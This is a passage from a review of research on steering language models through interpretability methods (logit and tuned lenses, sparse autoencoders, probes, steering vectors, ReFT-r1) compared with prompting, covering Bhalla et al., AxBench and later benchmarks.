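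The directions of the edits give this second possibility some support. Bhalla and colleagues averaged each method's edits for a topic and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On GPT2-small, the logit lens and tuned lens scored 0.8 with each other, and probes and steering vectors scored 0.68, as one would expect of methods that share a matrix or a training set. The SAE edits were somewhat similar to steering vectors (0.22) and probes (0.19), but almost perpendicular to the logit lens (−0.039). Two random directions in GPT2-small's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. On Gemma2-2b, the SAE and logit lens scored 0.052.

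So two methods can both make a model write about coffee while pushing its activations in unrelated directions. The researchers speculate that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to pick up what is already in the text, whereas the lenses are designed to find what the model will output next. However, the average edit includes any reconstruction error that does not cancel out, so the comparison may partly reflect poor reconstruction on both models.

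The choice of layer probably helped the lenses as well. Bhalla and colleagues repeated the tests at every layer of GPT2-small, using the three topics (beauty, coffee and dogs) for which they had SAE features at every layer. With the same α at each layer, SAEs and probes performed similarly at all but the first and last layers, steering vectors improved modestly with depth, and the lenses improved drastically in later layers. The main comparison on this model used layer 9 of 12, which gave the lenses an advantage they would lack in earlier layers. A much larger α raised the success rates of the lenses and steering vectors to nearly 100% at every layer, so the early layers can be steered, but they need stronger edits.

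### A test that suits the logit lens

This points to a problem with the measure of success. A logit-lens edit directly promotes the word the benchmark looks for, so it could pass without finding anything the model uses to represent the concept. This doesn't matter much if the claim is only that the edit controls the output, because the experimenter wanted the word and got it. But it makes the result weaker evidence that the lens gives correct explanations.

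Two sample outputs for San Francisco in the first version illustrate the difference. At the highest strength, steering with the logit lens makes Gemma2-2b recommend a book on "Francisco Goya, Francisco Goya" and then repeat "Francisco". It has promoted a token that the city's name shares with the Spanish painter's. The SAE's output at its highest strength never names the city, but contains "San Marin", "Tib" and "Golden Emb", which look like pieces of Marin, Tiburon, the Golden Gate and the Embarcadero, all in or near San Francisco. Both texts are poor, and neither contains the full phrase "San Francisco". But the SAE seems to have steered the model towards the city, which a keyword test cannot detect.

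Bhalla and colleagues reasonably defend their benchmark as "a kind of upper bound", a measure of how well existing methods work in the easiest of settings. They chose topics partly because the logit lens has a token for them. If a method cannot reliably get a model to mention coffee when the prompt allows it, there is little reason to trust it to make a model more honest. This defence supports the pessimistic finding that every interpretability method did worse than a plain instruction. It gives less support to the ranking of the methods, because the easiest setting for a lens may not be the easiest for an SAE, whose features can represent things that no single word captures.

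The revision partly addresses this with three harder concepts, tested on Gemma2-2b and Llama3-8b: religious speech, gendered language, and answering in French to an English prompt. The researchers gave the logit lens ten relevant tokens for religion, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy", and ten for gender, including "she", "her" and "herself". They again measured success on these two concepts with keyword detectors, so the objection still applies. For French they used a language detector, which would have avoided the objection, but they could not apply the logit lens to French. ReFT-r1 had no proper French feature either, so they used its feature for "French connective and referential pronouns" instead.

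Prompting generally did best here too, with its largest lead on French, and no other method was consistent across concepts and models. However, Bhalla and colleagues found that the logit lens was best at working the concept into a sensible answer. One output about being outdoors continued with "I love taking pictures of God's beautiful creation", which fits both the prompt and the concept. SAE edits more often led to repetition or nonsense, such as the claim that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". These examples are better evidence for the lens than the keyword scores are, because they show more than the presence of a word, but there are only a few, and the researchers selected them.

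The revision also changed some of the conclusions. Bhalla and colleagues had suggested that steering becomes more feasible as models become more capable, based on three models that differed in many ways besides capability. The revised discussion of results omits this suggestion. They had also described SAEs as a balance between explanation and control that suffers from the problems of both. In the revision, they instead present supervised dictionaries such as ReFT-r1 as the compromise between explanation and control, for users who have the data and computing power.

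In both versions of the paper, Bhalla et al. recommend the lenses for explanation but consider steering vectors and prompting more promising for practical control, because a vocabulary of single tokens is too crude for most things people want to steer. This advice doesn't follow directly from the scores, since steering vectors did worse than the lenses. It depends on a judgement about which methods could extend to harder concepts, and prompting was the only consistent winner on the three such concepts they tried.

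## Later tests of feature choice, lenses and prompting

In January 2025, between the two versions of the paper, a much larger benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested several of the same methods. It used 500 concepts for each task, compared with ten topics in Bhalla et al. Wu, Arora and colleagues list Bhalla et al. among earlier benchmarks that rely on "a limited set of tasks". The *AXBENCH* concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

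### AxBench

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each concept they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and let it write up to 128 tokens in reply. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

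3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A reply of "Yoga Yoga Yoga Yoga" to a question about tax would get nothing.

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection figures below are the probabilities that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, 2B (layers 10, 20) | Steering, 9B (layers 20, 31) | Steering, average |
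|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.701, 0.722 | 0.777, 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.637, 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.637, 0.641 | 0.602, 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633, 0.509 | 0.630, 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Steering vector | 0.942 | 0.297, 0.178 | 0.322, 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.177, 0.151 | 0.191, 0.140 | 0.165 |
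| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.166, 0.132 | 0.186, 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095, 0.091 | 0.108, 0.099 | 0.098 |

To test prompting, Wu and colleagues had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, trains small matrices that it adds to the model's own weights. Three other ways of learning a direction had average steering scores between 0.026 and 0.127.

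The linear probe is about as clear a case of the predict/control discrepancy as one could ask for. It was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, tries to avoid this by training one vector w for both jobs. On a text with activations hᵢ, it detects the concept with

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w).

During training, the method takes the mean m of the k largest values aᵢ in the text and edits every activation to hᵢ + m·w. Training adjusts w so that this edit makes more probable the example replies that contain the concept, and it penalizes the values aᵢ outside the top k. Fitting w to a spurious correlation that helped detection but didn't affect the output would do little to improve the training objective. The method requires someone to name the concept and supply data, in this case 144 examples written partly by GPT-4o mini at a tiny cost.

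AxBench confirms that prompting steers best and that SAEs steer badly, on far more concepts and without a keyword test. The SAEs did badly even though Wu and colleagues added the feature's decoder direction straight to the activation, which avoids the reconstruction error that handicapped SAEs in the earlier paper. Prompting's lead also grew with model size, since prompting improved a great deal from 2B to 9B and ReFT-r1 did not.

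But Wu and colleagues did not steer with the logit lens or the tuned lens, so AxBench does not test Bhalla et al.'s distinctive finding that these lenses performed strongly.

### Were the labels at fault?

Bhalla and colleagues blamed poor labels for the weakness of SAEs. Wu and colleagues partly agree, noting that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single tokens and miss abstractions. But when they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best detected each concept in the training data, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering got very slightly worse. If the only problem were that labels misdescribe what activates a feature, steering should have improved.

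As Anthropic had pointed out, the contexts that activate a feature need not match its effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how well descriptions captured both. They proposed two ways of describing a feature based on its effect on the output. Combining these with the usual input-based descriptions did best on both tests.

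In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) quantified the distinction with two measures. For both, they start with the logit lens, applying the unembedding matrix to a feature's decoder direction. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens and treat them as the tokens the feature should promote.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions and compute

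(1 − r/V) · p,

where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this quantity with the edit minus the same quantity without it.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess". Features rarely scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores were high in the last third.

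Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1. SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. But their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for gains of about 86% and 21%. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rest of the improvement.

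The filtered average also seems to cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores they quote for rival methods cover all 500. The filter doesn't help a user if the feature for their concept fails it. Despite these reservations, selecting features by their output clearly helps, but SAEs still scored only about half as high as prompting.

This also gives the logit lens some support. A feature gets a high output score if its direction, read through the unembedding matrix, points at tokens that the model then becomes likely to produce. The SAE features that steer well are thus the ones that behave most like a logit-lens edit. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE edits were, on average, nearly perpendicular to logit-lens edits, which would fit with their choosing features by what activates them.

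Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, examined whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful for steering. They used a purely input-side measure of interpretability, in which a language model described a feature and then predicted which unseen texts would activate it. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the study found some correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering, most pronounced for SAEs that keep very few features active. The correlation is too weak for either to serve as a proxy for the other.

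### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen made the most direct attempt to repair the labels. They replaced machine-written labels with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on topics from cooking and sports to law and physics.

Their procedure treats each SAE feature as a ready-made probe. For every post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predict a tag such as "baseball" if the share exceeds a threshold. They score the match between feature and tag with a version of F1 adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. The score is high when the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

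They steered Gemma-2-9b-it at layers 17 and 32, developing the method on layer 32 and holding out layer 17 as a check. For each pair, they tried strengths from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions and chose the best by cross-validation. They present this per-feature tuning as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they also chose the strength separately for each concept, though they used fewer instructions.

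On several forums, the steered model scored about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, and several times the score Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. In one high-scoring example, the model was asked for the French for "good evening" with an "alcohol" feature turned up. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the judge gave it 1.5 out of 2. With a "China" feature turned up, the model recommended the Forbidden City when asked for sights in Montgomery, Alabama. This answer included the concept perfectly but ignored the instruction, and it scored zero.

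Stack Exchange tags are simpler than the AxBench concepts used for the LoRA figure, which weakens the comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new tags, where it also improved and still scored higher than steering overall. However, the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone, which suggests that the features did represent the topics in their new labels and that steering's remaining losses were in fluency or in following the instruction.

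Surprisingly, performance fell only modestly when they removed the output score from the procedure. Features chosen only because their activity matched a human tag still steered well, and they beat randomly chosen features even when both groups kept their old Neuronpedia labels. These results fit poorly with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that input activations have little predictive power for finding good steering features, and with AxBench, where selecting features by detection failed.

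A likely reason is that Wu and colleagues started from a given concept and had to find a feature for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started from all the features and all the tags and kept the 50 pairs that matched best. An SAE could easily contain many features that steer well toward some topic without containing one for the topic a particular user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it, so their success may not extend far beyond Gemma.

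A concept may also be spread over several features, in which case a test that edits only one of them will understate what the SAE has learned. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once, chosen by how differently they behave on examples with and without the desired behaviour. Steering sometimes improved when they replaced the lower-ranked half of the 100 chosen features with random ones from slightly further down the ranking, so the ranking did not always select the best features.

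Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. Over five runs per setting, this usually improved results by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama2-7B's text less toxic, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. With the same selection rule on Gemma2-2B, success went from 73.77% to 73.79%. It is also hard to see how some of the added features relate in meaning to the originals. For detoxification, the method added a feature about programming errors because its direction resembled that of a feature labelled as differing perspectives in relationships. Liu and colleagues did not compare these results with prompting.

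### What the logit lens can predict

None of these tests steered by editing through a lens. Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* comes closest to checking the lens results, using the logit lens to predict whether ordinary steering vectors will work. Billa took prompts with one correct next word and measured how often the logit lens ranked that word first at each layer. Billa then steered with the difference in mean activations and recorded the change in the target word's probability.

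On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found nothing up to layer 15 and then improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering became effective at about the same depth. An edit at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while one at layer 13 had no effect. A trained probe classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. This is stronger evidence for the predict/control discrepancy than Bhalla and colleagues' probes gave, because the same concept was easy to detect at layers where it could not be steered.

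For four of five groups of prompts, steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7% of the largest effect available at any layer. The tuned lens reads early layers better than the logit lens, but it was less useful for choosing where to steer. The layers chosen with it gave 100%, 88%, 47%, 8% and −2% of the largest effect. Its learned correction detects information that the model has not yet converted into a form the model's output matrix can use.

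The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 partly reflect concepts that the lens could not read and that nobody could steer. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed above 0.8 on three other models. The rule about layers does not hold on AxBench, where steering vectors did better at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 20 (0.297 against 0.178). The 9B model shows the same pattern. Perhaps an early edit gives the model more layers in which to work a topic into a sensible reply, whereas producing a single target word only takes an edit near the end. If so, the late layers that Bhalla and colleagues used suit a keyword test better than they suit open-ended steering.

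### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it will be much use in production. More fundamentally, a prompt that makes a model write about coffee doesn't test whether a feature represents coffee. If steering with that feature works less well than the prompt, that is no evidence that the explanation of the feature is wrong.

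This seems right for the claim about correctness. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, give a small illustration from image models. They asked eight machine-learning practitioners to debug a classifier, first with explanations only and then with the ability to turn features up and down. All eight moved from inspecting features to testing hypotheses about them, and six based their trust on how the model responded, where a plausible explanation alone would not have been enough. No prompt would have served that purpose. (The explanations always came first, so some of the change may be practice.)

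The objection fails for the claim about usefulness, because someone who wants a model to mention coffee, or to stop being rude, has no reason to care that the prompt had an unfair advantage. A useful method of control has to beat the easiest alternative or do something the alternative can't. Wu and colleagues mention one possible advantage of steering, which is that users can bypass prompts with jailbreaks, but AxBench does not test whether steering resists jailbreaks any better.

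Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, tested ways to make Gemma-2-9b-it answer entirely in lower-case letters. A direct instruction worked 80% of the time. A steering vector, with no instruction in the prompt, worked 95.56% of the time, and two single SAE features reached 91.11% and 92.22%. The labels of those two features had no apparent connection with lower case, so they did not explain the features' effect. For output in JSON, a format for structured data, the steering vector reached 97.56%, while the best SAE feature reached 43.9%, below the 67.07% achieved by adding the word "JSON" to the prompt.

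These results come from single runs on narrow formatting rules, and Xie built the steering vector from the model's activations under the same instruction that the vector later outperformed. Still, they make it hard to claim that prompting is always best. Steering may have an advantage for rules that apply to every token because it acts constantly, whereas the model can gradually stop following an instruction.

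### Reversal, reuse and side effects

Two evaluations from late 2026 measure qualities that success and coherence don't capture. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) separately measures how well a method predicts an edit's effect and how good the edits chosen with it are. In experiments that removed parts of GPT-2-small, predictors that allowed for interactions between pairs of components predicted unseen effects more accurately but did not reliably choose better edits. An edit's effect can be good on average but vary widely from prompt to prompt. Training the predictor directly on the loss from each choice reduced that loss by 18.5% on GPT-2-small and 8.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

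Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes six measures for edits to a small set of sites in a model. They include whether the effect grows steadily with strength (dose response), whether the opposite edit undoes it, whether it works on new prompts and how much it changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. An edit can do perfectly on one measure and fail others. When Zhang steered Qwen3-1.7B towards or away from refusing requests, the response rose with each increase in strength in all 48 tests, but the edit never reached its target at the standard strength, and reversing it never restored the original behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues report that success increased with strength for every method, and Zhang's result is a reason not to infer too much from that increase.

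In Qwen3-4B, edits transferred poorly to new multiple-choice questions. They recovered about 99% of the intended change when Zhang kept the chosen sites but recalculated the strengths using the new questions' answers, and about 2% when everything was fixed in advance. Bhalla and colleagues applied fixed vectors to new prompts, so their success rates already reflect the difficulty of transfer, though only for easy topics.

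They did not measure how their edits affected unrelated tasks. Their coherence score covers only the text the experimenter was trying to change. Zhang ran the multiple-choice edits on 32 separate prompts and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The averages ran from 0.110 to 0.582, over a hundred times the limit of 0.001 that Zhang had set for changes to other behaviour. The procedure for choosing the edits did not penalise such changes, so lower figures may be possible.
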